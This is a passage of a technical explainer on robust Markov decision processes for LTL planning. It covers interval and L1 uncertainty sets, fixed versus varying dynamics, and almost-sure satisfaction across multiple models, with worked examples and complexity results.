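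Suppose the robot shuttles between s4 and s5, and "east" at s4 reaches s5 with a probability between l and 1 and otherwise leaves the robot at s4. The pair (s5, served) has number 2 and (s4, waiting) has number 1. The highest number in this group is even, so the algorithm deletes (s5, served) and checks whether nature can stay at (s4, waiting). This requires a distribution in the uncertainty set that puts all its probability on s4, which exists only if l = 0. If it exists, nature wins and the value is 0. If l is positive, the algorithm finds no losing group and the value is 1. Checking whether the distribution exists is a small linear program, so the search handles lower bounds of zero directly.

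*Computing how often nature gets there.* Outside the losing groups, nature can only try to steer the run into one. The algorithm finds the highest probability of this with a linear program in which probability flows through the states like water through pipes. The variable $x_s$ is the expected number of visits to state s, and $f_{s,s'}$ is the expected number of moves from s to s′. For the grid policy "east, then south" and the formula F goal, with the intervals in the table above, the program is:

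$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & f_{1,4}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_0=1+f_{0,0}, && f_{0,0}+f_{0,1}=x_0, && 0.5\,x_0\le f_{0,1}\le 0.7\,x_0,\\
& x_1=f_{0,1}, && f_{1,2}+f_{1,4}=x_1, && 0.4\,x_1\le f_{1,4}\le 0.6\,x_1
\end{aligned}
$$

Nature chooses the ratio $f_{s,s'}/x_s$, which is not linear. Multiplying each bound by $x_s$ makes the constraint linear without changing what it allows. In this example, the first line of constraints forces $f_{0,1}=1$, so the robot certainly leaves s0, although nature can make it visit s0 up to twice on average. The minimum of $f_{1,4}$ is then 0.4, the value robust value iteration approached. Both calculations take polynomial time.

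**Improving the policy.** Given the values $v^{\sigma}$ of the current policy σ, the algorithm checks every action by looking one step ahead:

$$\nu(s,a)=\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v^{\sigma}_{s'}$$

If an action's value is higher than its state's current value, the policy switches to the best such action. This step is enough for reaching a target, but it can miss the best plan for repeated service. Suppose the robot's current policy goes west at s4 and eventually falls into the dead end s3. Every state then has value 0 for the repeated-service formula, so no action at s4 looks better one step ahead, even though the robot could shuttle between s4 and s5 forever.

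When no one-step improvement exists, the algorithm takes each group of states that share a value r below 1. It keeps only the actions that preserve this value and restricts nature to distributions that keep the average value at r. A separate procedure then checks whether the planner can satisfy the formula with probability 1 without leaving the group. If so, the policy switches to that plan. Nature can now either keep the run in the group, where the formula holds with probability 1, or pick a distribution excluded from the check, which raises the average value above r. In the example, the check finds the plan that shuttles between s4 and s5, and the values of both states rise from 0 to 1.

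The algorithm stops when neither kind of improvement exists, and Asadi and colleagues prove that the policy is then optimal. It terminates because each round gives a strictly better policy and there are finitely many policies, but the bound on the number of rounds is exponential in the number of states. It needs only polynomial memory, whereas the game with all its corners can be exponentially large. A polynomial-time algorithm for the whole problem would also solve stochastic parity games in polynomial time, which is a long-standing open problem.

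### What the experiments show

Asadi and colleagues implemented their method in Python and compared it with explicitly reducing the problem to a game and solving that game with an existing policy-iteration algorithm. They ran both on a laptop processor with 16 GB of memory, stopped any run after 120 seconds and averaged over ten random seeds. The three benchmarks were Garnet, a family of randomly generated MDPs; Inventory, in which an agent orders stock against uncertain demand; and Frozen Lake, a grid with slippery moves and holes. The two methods returned the same values on all three.

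| Benchmark with N states | Next states per action | Explicit reduction | Asadi and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garnet | about √N | exceeds 120 s at a few hundred states | scales to markedly larger models |
| Inventory | about √N | exceeds 120 s at a few hundred states | solves up to about 1,200 states |
| Frozen Lake | at most 3 | solves more than 10,000 states | about 10 times slower at equal size |

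On Garnet and Inventory, the new method was between 10 and 100 times faster at the largest sizes the reduction could handle. The difference is mostly due to the number of next states. A Garnet model with 400 states has 20 next states for each action, so the number of corners can reach the hundreds of thousands. On Frozen Lake, a ball around three next states has about six corners, so the game stays small and the time spent solving many linear programs dominates. Parity objectives took somewhat longer than reachability for both methods, and both needed far fewer rounds than the worst-case bound allows.

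These sizes are modest for temporal-logic planning because the states are product states. With a three-state automaton, 1,200 of them can correspond to as few as 400 grid cells. The comparison also omits robust value iteration, which needs no list of corners either, since it solves each worst-case minimisation by sorting. Value iteration may well be faster when every lower bound is positive and an approximate answer is good enough, but the experiments do not test this.

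### Other shapes of uncertainty set

Intervals limit each probability separately. An *L1 ball* instead limits the total deviation from an estimate $\hat p$:

$$\sum_{s'}\big|p(s')-\hat p(s')\big|\;\le\;\delta$$

Nature's best response is again easy to find. It moves up to δ/2 of probability from the next states with the highest values to the one with the lowest. If the estimate is (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) for next states with values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average value is 0.68. With δ = 0.2, nature moves 0.1 from the first state to the last, and the average drops to 0.60.

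With three next states, this ball contains exactly the same distributions as intervals of ±0.1 around the estimate. With many next states, the two sets differ a great deal. Suppose 20 next states each have an estimated probability of 0.05. Intervals of ±0.05 allow nature to reduce ten of these probabilities to zero and double the other ten, which moves half of the total probability. An L1 ball with δ = 0.1 also allows any single probability to change by 0.05, but nature can move only 0.05 in total. When there are many next states, converting a limit on total error into intervals therefore admits distributions that far exceed that limit.

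Describing an L1 ball using only inequalities on the probabilities takes exponentially many inequalities. Asadi and colleagues add one variable for each next state, representing the size of its deviation, so the number of inequalities grows only linearly. The rest of their method stays the same. The method also works for general polytopes, which can express constraints such as "landing in s4 is at least as likely as landing in s1". For these sets, nature's minimisation is an ordinary linear program. The method does not cover curved sets, such as ellipsoids or balls defined by a statistical divergence, but robust value iteration can still use them if a program can solve nature's minimisation accurately enough.

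*Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses another kind of uncertainty set, in which an action leads to a set of states with a known probability, but nothing is known about which state in the set comes next. If an action leads with probability 0.7 to a set of two states with values 0.9 and 0.5, and otherwise to a state with value 0.1, the worst-case value is 0.7 · 0.5 + 0.3 · 0.1 = 0.38. When a set has at least two states and one of them is in no other set, nature can give that state probability zero, so graph preservation generally fails in such models. The paper computes optimal robust plans for LTL formulas and, to save time, uses limit-deterministic automata, which are deterministic after a certain point in the run.

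### Tools

Suilen and colleagues find that much of the dynamic programming for robust MDPs came from artificial intelligence research, while the more mature tools come from formal methods. The model checkers PRISM and Storm implement these algorithms. Course slides on PRISM's website teach robust dynamic programming with the same robot grid, adding an adjustable error to some of its probabilities. IntervalMDP.jl, a Julia package, specialises in value iteration for interval MDPs. It can run on graphics processors, which suit the method because each round updates all states independently.

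Anyone planning for an LTL formula with these tools should check how the tool treats lower bounds of zero. A tool that computes the end components once and assumes that they hold for every model in the set can report a guarantee of 1 when the true worst-case probability is 0.

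## Does it matter whether the unknown dynamics are fixed or can change at every step?

With *fixed dynamics*, nature chooses one transition function before the run and keeps it, while with *varying dynamics* it may choose again at every step. Robust value iteration assumes varying dynamics, but planners often expect the unknown probabilities to stay the same for the whole run. The difference does not matter for reaching a target if the uncertainty set is rectangular. For some LTL formulas, however, the guaranteed probability of satisfaction is 1 with fixed dynamics and 0 with varying dynamics.

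The fixed and varying assumptions go by several names. Suilen and colleagues trace them to Iyengar, who called them static and dynamic uncertainty, and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, who independently called them time-stationary and time-varying models. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2006), in *Model-checking Markov chains in the presence of uncertainties*, drew the same distinction for interval Markov chains, which are interval MDPs with one action per state. In that literature, "uncertain Markov chain" means the dynamics are fixed and "interval Markov decision process" means they can vary, even though only nature, not the planner, has a choice.

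### Three kinds of uncertainty set

In the rectangular sets of the previous section, nature chooses independently for each state and action, so these sets are called (s,a)-rectangular. In an s-rectangular set, choices in different states are independent, but actions in the same state may share an unknown. In a non-rectangular set, choices in different states are linked.

The survey by Suilen and colleagues has a small example of each. State s0 has two actions, which lead to s1 with probabilities p and q, and state s2 has one action, which leads to s0 with probability r.

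| Uncertainty set | Kind |
|---|---|
| p, q and r each in [0.1, 0.9] | rectangular by state and action |
| p in [0.1, 0.4], q = 2p, r in [0.1, 0.9] | rectangular by state only |
| p in [0.1, 0.4], q = 2p, r = p | non-rectangular |

A list of expert models is generally non-rectangular, because nature has to use the same expert's numbers in every cell.

With an s-rectangular set, the value can depend on whether nature sees the planner's action before choosing. In another of the survey's examples, action a leads to s1 with probability x and action b leads to s2 with the same probability x, which lies in [0.1, 0.9]. Rewards of 50 at s1 and 100 at s2 reproduce the survey's numbers. If nature sees the action, it sets x = 0.9 against a and x = 0.1 against b, and the expected reward is 55 either way. If it does not, it has to use one x for both actions. The planner can then toss a fair coin between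 them, which earns

$$\tfrac12\big(50x+100(1-x)\big)+\tfrac12\big(100x+50(1-x)\big)=75$$

for every x. Always picking a would still earn only 55 in the worst case, because nature may know the plan even though it does not see the coin. Satisfaction probabilities of 0.5 and 1 in place of the rewards would give guarantees of 0.55 and 0.75. Research on s-rectangular sets normally assumes that nature does not see the last action, though Suilen and colleagues find that authors often leave this unstated.

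### Where the two assumptions agree

Iyengar proved that fixed and varying dynamics give the same worst-case value for (s,a)-rectangular sets when the planner and nature both use stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. If the robot follows the same rule every time it visits a state, its chance of reaching the target from there does not depend on how it arrived. The distribution that minimizes this chance is therefore the same on every visit, so nature gains nothing by changing it. In a model without loops, the distinction does not matter because no state is visited twice.

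*Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (Bart, Delahaye and colleagues, 2017) also proves that, for interval Markov chains, the lowest and highest probabilities of reaching a target are the same whether the transition probabilities are fixed or can vary within their intervals at each visit to a state. For any chain with varying probabilities, the proof constructs one chain with fixed probabilities that is at most as likely to reach the target, and another that is at least as likely.

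If the set of models is (s,a)-rectangular, a planner with memory cannot raise its guarantee of reaching a target by learning the probabilities during the run, even when the dynamics are fixed. On the robot grid with intervals, the guarantee for F goal was 0.4. This worst case occurs in one fixed model, where "south" at s1 leads to s4 with probability 0.4 and "south" at the start leads to s4 and s1 with probability 0.05 each. Even a planner that knew this model from the start could not do better than 0.4 in it. Learning could still improve the result in more favorable models, but the guarantee covers only the worst case.

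### How a formula separates them

Suppose a robot repeatedly tries an action with two outcomes. From state c, it moves to a state labelled a with probability p or to a state labelled b with probability 1 − p, then returns to c. Here p lies in [0.1, 0.9]. The formula X a ∧ X X X b requires outcome a on the first try and b on the second.

| | p fixed | p varying |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability | 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01 |
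| Highest probability | 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81 |

If the dynamics are fixed, the satisfaction probability is p(1 − p), so making the first required outcome unlikely makes the second likely. If the dynamics can change at every step, nature can make both outcomes unlikely by setting p = 0.1 for the first try and p = 0.9 for the second. The drone example in the previous section had the same lower bounds, but the link there was between two legs of a flight rather than two visits to one state.

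The automaton for the formula must record whether the first try has happened, so the product contains state c twice, once before each try. Each copy has its own interval [0.1, 0.9]. The equivalence result still holds on the product, where the lowest probability is again 0.01 if nature fixes one distribution for each product state. But nature can then give the single state c two different values, which fixed dynamics do not allow.

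Dutreix and Coogan state that, in their method, the same transition may take different probabilities at different automaton states, so its probability can depend on the history of the run. This fits their assumption that the dynamics vary. Benedikt, Lenhardt and Worrell (2013), in *LTL Model Checking of Interval Markov Chains*, assume fixed dynamics and therefore reject the same reduction. In their product, one unknown appears in many places, and treating the copies as separate intervals would lose the correlation between them. The robust LTL methods of the previous section also work on the product, so their guarantees are for varying dynamics.

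The gap can be as large as possible when the interval includes 0 and 1. Let p lie in [0, 1] and ask that the same outcome eventually occurs twice in a row:

$$F\big((a\wedge X X\,a)\vee(b\wedge X X\,b)\big)$$

For any fixed p, two consecutive outcomes agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least 0.5, so an endless run contains two matching outcomes in a row with probability 1. With varying dynamics, nature forces b after every a and a after every b, so the outcomes alternate forever and the satisfaction probability is 0. Nature's choice needs to depend only on the automaton's state, which records the last outcome.

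Chatterjee, Sen and Henzinger (2008), in *Model-Checking ω-Regular Properties of Interval Markov Chains*, also note that the two assumptions can give different answers. They refer to an example by Sen and colleagues in PCTL, a logic whose formulas can contain probability bounds. In PCTL, the answers can differ even within one step. The claim "the next outcome is a with probability at least 0.5, or it is b with probability at least 0.5" holds for every fixed p, because the probabilities p of a and 1 − p of b cannot both be below 0.5. Under varying dynamics, PCTL requires one of the two bounds to hold for every choice nature could make, and neither does.

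### The cost of keeping the dynamics fixed

For the two-try formula, the worst fixed p minimises the polynomial p(1 − p). Longer formulas and more unknown probabilities give longer polynomials in more variables, which can have many local optima. Given a polynomial whose terms are products of constants and factors such as x or 1 − x, Benedikt and colleagues build a chain and a small deterministic automaton for which the satisfaction probability equals the polynomial up to a known constant factor. Finding the best fixed probabilities is therefore NP-hard. If the dynamics can vary, the method of Asadi and colleagues computes the worst case for a given chain and deterministic parity automaton in polynomial time.

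The fixed case is still decidable. Benedikt and colleagues show that polynomial memory is enough when the automaton is given. For an LTL formula, their general bound is exponential memory, or polynomial memory if the number of unknown probabilities is limited in advance. They also prove that the problem of reaching a target can be solved in polynomial time, in line with the equivalence above. Chatterjee and colleagues find a similar contrast for a version of PCTL extended with "infinitely often" conditions. Under fixed dynamics, the problem needs at most polynomial memory but is NP-hard and coNP-hard. Under varying dynamics, it is in coNP, so every violation has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time.

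*An Efficient Synthesis Algorithm for Parametric Markov Chains Against Linear Time Properties* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2016) presents one of two practical methods for fixed dynamics. The method replaces each transition's probability interval with a variable and uses the same variable wherever that transition appears in the product. It then writes the satisfaction probability as a system of equations and passes it to a solver that can decide whether suitable values exist. The paper gives the complexity as linear in the size of the chain and exponential in the length of the formula. The method requires every candidate chain to have the same support.

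Benedikt and colleagues adapt expectation maximisation, a standard method for fitting statistical models. Their algorithm starts with initial values for the unknown probabilities and computes how often, on average, successful runs use each uncertain transition. It then resets the probabilities in proportion to these counts and repeats. In the two-try example, every successful run uses a once and b once, so one update sets p to 0.5, which gives the true maximum of 0.25.

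The algorithm converges, but it may stop at a local optimum. For example, if p lies in [0.1, 0.8], the lowest value of p(1 − p) is 0.09, at p = 0.1, but the function also has a local minimum of 0.16 at p = 0.8. A local search that stops there would report a guarantee that is too high.

Wiesemann and colleagues found a similar pattern for discounted reward. Suilen and colleagues summarise their results, which assume fixed dynamics, in a table. Its last column covers computing the worst case of a given policy.

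| Uncertainty set | Rectangular by | Policies that suffice | Worst case of a given policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | state and action | stationary, deterministic | polynomial |
| Convex | state | stationary, randomised | polynomial |
| Convex | neither | history-dependent, randomised | NP-hard |
| Nonconvex | state and action | stationary, deterministic | NP-hard |
| Nonconvex | state | history-dependent, randomised | NP-hard |
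| Nonconvex | neither | history-dependent, randomised | NP-hard |

A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, so an interval is convex but a list of two different models is not. The coin toss that raised 55 to 75 is an example of the randomised policies in the second row.

These results do not apply directly to temporal logic, because a discounted reward is a sum over single steps, while a formula can relate distant steps. But they help explain why LTL is hard with fixed dynamics. Even if the original uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular, all product states that contain the same original state must share the same dynamics, so the uncertainty set on the product is non-rectangular.

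"NP-hard" here means that some sets of the given kind are hard. A short list of models is not one of the hard sets, because a program can check a given finite-memory plan in each model in turn. Finding the plan is the difficult part. Raskin and Sankur prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some plan achieves the required probabilities in both of two models, even if the only cycles are self-loops (transitions from a state directly back to itself).

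### Does independence waste what the planner learns?

Raskin and Sankur object to treating nature's choices at each step as independent. They call this a simplifying assumption that gives overly pessimistic guarantees because it ignores what the planner learns from the history of the run. Their motivating example is a medical treatment for two populations of patients whom doctors cannot tell apart in advance. Each patient stays in the same population throughout treatment, so the response to early doses can guide later ones.

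In one of their examples, the planner can repeat a harmless test before choosing between two final actions. One action reaches the target only in model 1, and the other only in model 2. Suppose the test comes out positive with probability 0.6 in model 1 and 0.4 in model 2. After 101 tests, a planner that follows the majority result picks the right action with probability about 0.98 in either model, and more tests bring this probability as close to 1 as desired.

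The smallest interval MDP that contains both models gives the test the interval [0.4, 0.6] and each final action a success probability in [0, 1], so the guaranteed probability of success is 0. Either of two simplifications is enough to cause this. Treating the two final actions as independent adds a model in which both fail, even if the dynamics are fixed. Allowing only the two original models, but letting the model change after the final action is chosen, also gives a guarantee of 0, because in the worst case the model changes to the one in which that action fails, so testing does not raise the guarantee.

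The objection is therefore right about lists of whole models and, as the loop shows, can also be right about LTL formulas on interval models. It does not apply to reaching a target in an interval MDP whose intervals really are independent, because learning cannot raise the guaranteed probability of reaching the target.

The rectangular calculation still gives a valid lower bound, because the dynamics it allows include the case where one of the original models holds throughout. It also takes little computation, and the bound may be good enough for many tasks. An engineer who needs a satisfaction probability of 0.95 and computes a rectangular bound of 0.96 does not need to solve the harder problem.

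A loose bound can, however, lead to the wrong plan. Suppose the planner can either enter the two-try loop or take a route that succeeds with a known probability of 0.05. The rectangular calculation gives the loop a lower bound of 0.01, so the planner takes the route. But if p is fixed, the loop succeeds with probability at least 0.09 and is the better choice.

When only a few probabilities are unknown, the planner can tighten the bound for a given plan by splitting the intervals into pieces, computing the varying-dynamics worst case for each piece, and taking the lowest result. The bound remains valid because any fixed p lies in one of the pieces. Splitting [0.1, 0.9] into eight equal pieces raises the bound for the loop from 0.01 to 0.08, close to the true 0.09. The lowest results come from the two end pieces, which give 0.1 · 0.8 and 0.8 · 0.1. Parameter lifting, which Suilen and colleagues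 list among the common techniques for models with shared unknowns, is based on this idea. However, the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of unknowns, and ten unknown probabilities with eight pieces each give about a billion.

### When varying dynamics are the right model

The choice between fixed and varying dynamics depends on whether a transition probability can differ between two visits to the same state within one run. Wind that changes from day to day but holds steady during each flight counts as fixed, because the satisfaction probability is about a single flight. Gusts that change during the flight and pedestrians who react to the robot call for varying dynamics.

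Coarse abstraction also calls for varying dynamics, since the robot can enter a cell at a different point each time. With the one-metre cells, its chance of reaching the next cell was 0.50 from the edge and 0.90 from the middle. Suppose the formula requires the first attempt to succeed and a later attempt from the same cell to fail. A fixed-dynamics calculation over [0.50, 0.90] guarantees a probability of at least 0.09. This guarantee is false if the robot starts the first attempt at the edge and the later one in the middle, because it then satisfies the formula with probability 0.50 · 0.10 = 0.05. *Specification-guided verification and abstraction refinement of mixed-monotone stochastic systems* (Dutreix and Coogan, 2021) builds interval Markov chains from continuous systems in this way. Varying dynamics can still be too pessimistic for such chains, since a real robot's entry points follow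 from its motion and are not chosen to make it fail.

Intervals estimated from data usually describe fixed dynamics. The 50 trials of "south" on the grid were used to estimate one number, which stays the same even though the estimate is imprecise. Verification methods often let an opponent choose the values within these intervals anyway. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) does this for LTL and derives probabilistic guarantees for interval models learned from samples. If the opponent may choose new values at each step, the resulting bound also holds for fixed dynamics, but it may be loose.

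Even an attacker can be modelled with fixed dynamics. *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems* (Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis, 2021) considers an attacker who changes the transition probabilities of a communication protocol within set limits, for example to make senders wait longer. The attacker chooses the altered probabilities once, so checking the protocol is a fixed-dynamics problem. Modelling an attacker who could watch the messages and keep adjusting the probabilities would require varying dynamics. Planners who simulate with an ensemble have the same choice, since they can keep one network for a whole simulated run (fixed) or draw a new one at every step (varying).

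A planner who cannot tell which assumption holds should assume varying dynamics if a valid guarantee matters more than a high one. If p is in fact fixed, the loop's guarantee of 0.01 still holds but is lower than necessary. If the planner promises 0.09 and p changes between the two tries, the true probability can be only a ninth of that.

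## When can one plan satisfy the formula with probability one in every model?

Some requirements must be satisfied with probability 1, such as the requirement that an embedded system's scheduler let every task make progress. A policy satisfies a formula *almost surely* in a model if its satisfaction probability in that model is 1. A planner with several models needs one policy that achieves this in all of them.

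A planner seeking probability one can consider either the worst case or the average over models. Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, prove that a policy's worst-case satisfaction probability is 1 exactly when its expected satisfaction probability is 1, for any weights that are positive on every model. This is because a weighted average of numbers no greater than 1 can equal 1 only if every number is 1. An expected probability just below 1 still limits how often the policy can fail in each model. If the smallest weight is 0.1 and the expected satisfaction probability is 0.999, the policy fails with probability at most 0.001/0.1 = 0.01 in any single model.

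### Only the possible transitions matter

Almost-sure satisfaction is slightly weaker than certainty. *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) illustrates this with a network that loses each message with probability p. A sender that keeps resending fails k times in a row with probability $p^k$, which tends to 0, so the message almost surely gets through. It does not *surely* get through, because the network could lose every copy, though with probability 0. The same argument works for every p below 1.

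This generalises to any finite MDP. Suppose a policy keeps the robot among states from which it always has some chance of reaching the target. Because there are finitely many states, there are a number of steps k and a probability ε > 0 such that, from each of these states, the robot reaches the target within k steps with probability at least ε. The probability of missing it for nk steps is then at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which tends to 0 as n grows. Changing the transition probabilities without changing their support may change ε, but the limit is still 0.

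A planner can therefore find the states from which F goal holds almost surely without using probabilities. It deletes every state that has no path to the goal, then every action that might lead to a deleted state, and repeats. On the robot grid, it first deletes the dead ends s2 and s3. Both actions at the hazard cell s1 can lead to s2, so it deletes s1 as well. From the start, "east" can lead to s1 and "south" to s3, so it also deletes the start, leaving only s4 and s5.

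For LTL formulas, the target is the set of accepting end components of the product. Raskin and Sankur recall that these components also depend only on the support.

### Experts who disagree only about the numbers

Chatterjee and colleagues extend this to lists of models. If two models have the same support, a finite-memory policy that satisfies a parity objective with probability one in one model also does so in the other.

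The proof combines the policy's memory with the model, which gives a finite Markov chain with no choices left. With probability 1, a run of this chain enters a *bottom component*, a group of states that it cannot leave and in which every state can reach every other. The run then visits every state in the group infinitely often, so it satisfies the objective exactly when the group's highest parity number is even. The policy succeeds almost surely if that number is even in every bottom component the run can reach. Two models with the same support give chains with the same graph, and therefore the same bottom components.

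The planner can therefore keep one model for each support and discard the rest. If thirty experts agree on which transitions are possible, the planner needs only one of their models, however much their probabilities differ. It also needs only one of the two versions of the robot grid, which give the move to s4 probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4.

The proof needs finite memory, because a policy that can count without limit may succeed with probability 1 in one model but not in another with the same support. Suppose a robot repeats a trial with outcomes a and b, and goes to the goal as soon as it has seen more b's than a's. If a has probability 0.5, the b's eventually outnumber the a's with probability 1. If a has probability 0.6, this happens with probability only 0.4/0.6, about 0.67. Restricting the planner to finite memory does not change which states it can win from, because Chatterjee and colleagues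 also prove that if any policy satisfies a parity objective almost surely in every model, some finite-memory policy does too.

### Transitions that rule out a model

Models with different supports are harder to handle, but the differences can help the planner. Chatterjee and colleagues use the example of a standard 52-card deck with one card missing. The player can look at the top card and reshuffle as often as they like, or guess the missing card, which ends the game. Each of the 52 candidate models has a different card missing.

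The player can win almost surely by drawing until 51 different cards have appeared and then naming the missing card, because each new card rules out the model in which that card is missing. This takes about 230 draws on average with fair shuffling. Unfair shuffling changes only the waiting time, provided every card in the deck can still come up. If the deck instead has one card duplicated, every card can come up in every model, so no draw rules out a model for certain. The player can then win with probability arbitrarily close to 1, but not exactly 1 (*limit-sure* winning).

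A transition is *revealing* if it is possible in some models but not in others, so observing it rules out the models where it is impossible. Van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023), in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*, track the set of models consistent with the run so far. This set can only shrink, because the true model does not change. They mention a robot that does not know the position of a fixed obstacle as a natural application.

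For Rabin objectives, another standard form to which LTL formulas can be reduced, Suilen (2024) proves in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* that a policy needs to know only the current state and the set of remaining models. The number of possible sets is exponential in the number of models, and van der Vegt and colleagues show that a policy may need that much memory.

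Their example has 2n models in n pairs. Each of the first n steps rules out exactly one model from a different pair. The policy then gets n guesses at the true model, just enough to try every model that remains. It has to remember which model each step ruled out, so it must distinguish $2^n$ cases. With 20 models and 40 states, the policy needs at least 1,024 memory states.

### A recursive algorithm

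Chatterjee and colleagues compute the states from which one policy can satisfy a parity objective almost surely in every model. Their algorithm first handles revealing transitions, then repeatedly removes states from which the planner cannot win.

A small example shows the steps. A robot in a hall has to collect a parcel, which is behind the left door in model 1 and behind the right door in model 2. The other door leads to a pit with no exit. The robot can also look for a note that says where the parcel is:

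| Action in the hall | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| look | "left" note 0.5, hall 0.5 | "right" note 0.5, hall 0.5 |
| go left | parcel 1 | pit 1 |
| go right | pit 1 | parcel 1 |

After finding a note, the robot can still go through either door, with the same results as before.

1. For every revealing transition, the algorithm calls itself on the smaller list of models in which the transition is possible. If the planner can win from the next state in all of those models, the algorithm redirects the transition to a new state called "win", and otherwise to one called "lose". Finding the "left" note is possible only in model 1, where the robot can then go left and collect the parcel, so this transition now leads to "win". Falling into the pit leads to "lose".
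2. It solves each model separately and keeps the states from which the planner can win almost surely in every one of them. The hall stays, because the robot could go left in model 1 and right in model 2.
3. It removes every action that can leave the remaining states in any model, and then every state with no action left. Both doors can lead to "lose", so only "look" survives in the hall.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. Looking almost surely finds a note in both models, so the hall stays and the algorithm reports that the robot can win from there.

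Suppose there is no note in model 2, so looking for one always leaves the robot in the hall. The first round gives the same result as before, but in the second round the only remaining action in model 2 keeps the robot in the hall forever. The algorithm therefore removes the hall. This is correct because finding no note after many attempts makes model 2 more likely but never certain.

The algorithm solves the models separately in step 2, so it is not obvious that one policy can win in all of them. Chatterjee and colleagues construct such a policy by cycling through the models' plans, following each for as many steps as there are states. The policy stops switching if it reaches "win" or an end component in which the current plan would settle.

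While the policy follows the plan for the true model, it has a positive chance of reaching one of these components, so it almost surely stops switching eventually. It may settle on the plan for a wrong model, but the policy still succeeds. If the true model allows the same transitions within the component, the run visits the same states infinitely often and satisfies the objective. If the true model also allows a transition out of the component, that transition is revealing and leads to "win", because step 3 removed every action that could lead to "lose".

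With Q the set of states, A the set of actions and E the set of models, the running time is

$$O\big(|Q|^4\cdot|E|\cdot|A|\cdot 2^{|E|}\big)$$

The last factor is the number of subsets of models, since the algorithm solves each subset once. Ten models have 1,024 subsets, while the 52 models of the card game have about $4.5\times 10^{15}$, even though a person can solve that game easily. Discarding models with duplicate supports first can greatly reduce this number. For example, if twenty experts' models have only three distinct supports, there are eight subsets instead of about a million.

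Suilen's algorithm for Rabin objectives uses a similar recursion. A Rabin objective is a list of conditions, and a run must satisfy at least one of them. For a single MDP, the standard method finds the states from which the planner can satisfy one particular condition, then checks whether the planner can reach those states with probability one. Suilen shows that this method fails for lists of models.

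In the counterexample, a run succeeds if it eventually stays in s1 forever or eventually stays in s2 forever. The only action at s1 keeps the run there in model 1. In model 2, the same action moves the run to s2 with probability 0.5, and once in s2 the run stays there. The run succeeds with probability one in both models, but the planner cannot tell at s1 which condition it will satisfy. Step 1 solves this problem by handling the revealing transitions first.

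### How hard is the problem?

A list of models resembles a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the planner sees only part of the current state. Here the hidden part is the index of the true model. Chatterjee and colleagues argue that the two are not equivalent, because a POMDP draws its hidden state at random, whereas the worst-case criterion lets an opponent choose the model. This difference does not affect almost-sure satisfaction, because the probabilities assigned to the models do not matter as long as each is positive.

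Suilen compares the complexity of deciding whether an almost-sure policy exists:

| Objective | Fixed number of models | Any number of models | POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target (F goal) | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Stay safe (G ¬hazard) | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Visit infinitely often (G F goal) | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
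| Stay from some point on (F G goal) | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| Parity or Rabin | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |

PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class. All known algorithms for them take exponential time in the worst case. The recursive algorithm can run in polynomial memory if it recomputes results instead of storing them, because each call has fewer models than the one before, so the recursion is never deeper than the number of models. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every POMDP. For LTL formulas, these results apply to the product, whose size also depends on the automaton's.

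Van der Vegt and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard by encoding logical puzzles as lists of models. In the formula

$$\forall x\,\exists y:\;(x\vee y)\wedge(\neg x\vee\neg y)$$

chance sets x and the planner then sets y. Each bracket becomes one model, in which the run reaches the target if the bracket is true. Since the planner does not know which model is true, it has to make both brackets true, which it can do by always giving y the opposite value of x. With many variables, finding such a strategy is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. If the policy may not use memory, the problem is NP-complete.

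Requiring probability one causes most of the difficulty. Suilen shows that requiring only a positive satisfaction probability in every model is as easy as solving each model separately, because a policy can choose at random among the models' individual plans.

In practice, a planner may not have to examine every subset of models. Van der Vegt and colleagues built a prototype, PAGE, on the model checker Storm. PAGE explores only part of the problem at a time and solves each part twice, treating the unexplored states first as won and then as lost. If both solutions give the same answer for the initial state, it can stop. It also reuses results, because a policy that wins in a set of models wins in every subset. They report that PAGE outperformed two existing methods for POMDPs in tests limited to 30 minutes and 32 GB of memory.

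### Independent uncertainty sets

An interval MDP in which every possible transition has a positive lower bound satisfies graph preservation, so solving any one of its models is enough, even if the dynamics vary. In the loop that has to produce the same outcome twice in a row, nature could prevent success by varying p within [0, 1]. With p in [0.1, 0.9], each outcome repeats the last one with probability at least 0.1 however p varies, so the satisfaction probability is 1 under both fixed and varying dynamics.

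If some lower bounds are zero, nature can choose among many supports. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs*, avoid listing them for rectangular uncertainty sets. Their algorithms need only the answers to two yes-or-no questions about a state s and a set of states B:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Can the planner force a chance of entering } B? &\quad \exists a\;\forall p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a):\; p(B)>0\\
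\text{Can nature force a chance of entering } B? &\quad \forall a\;\exists p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a):\; p(B)>0
\end{aligned}
$$

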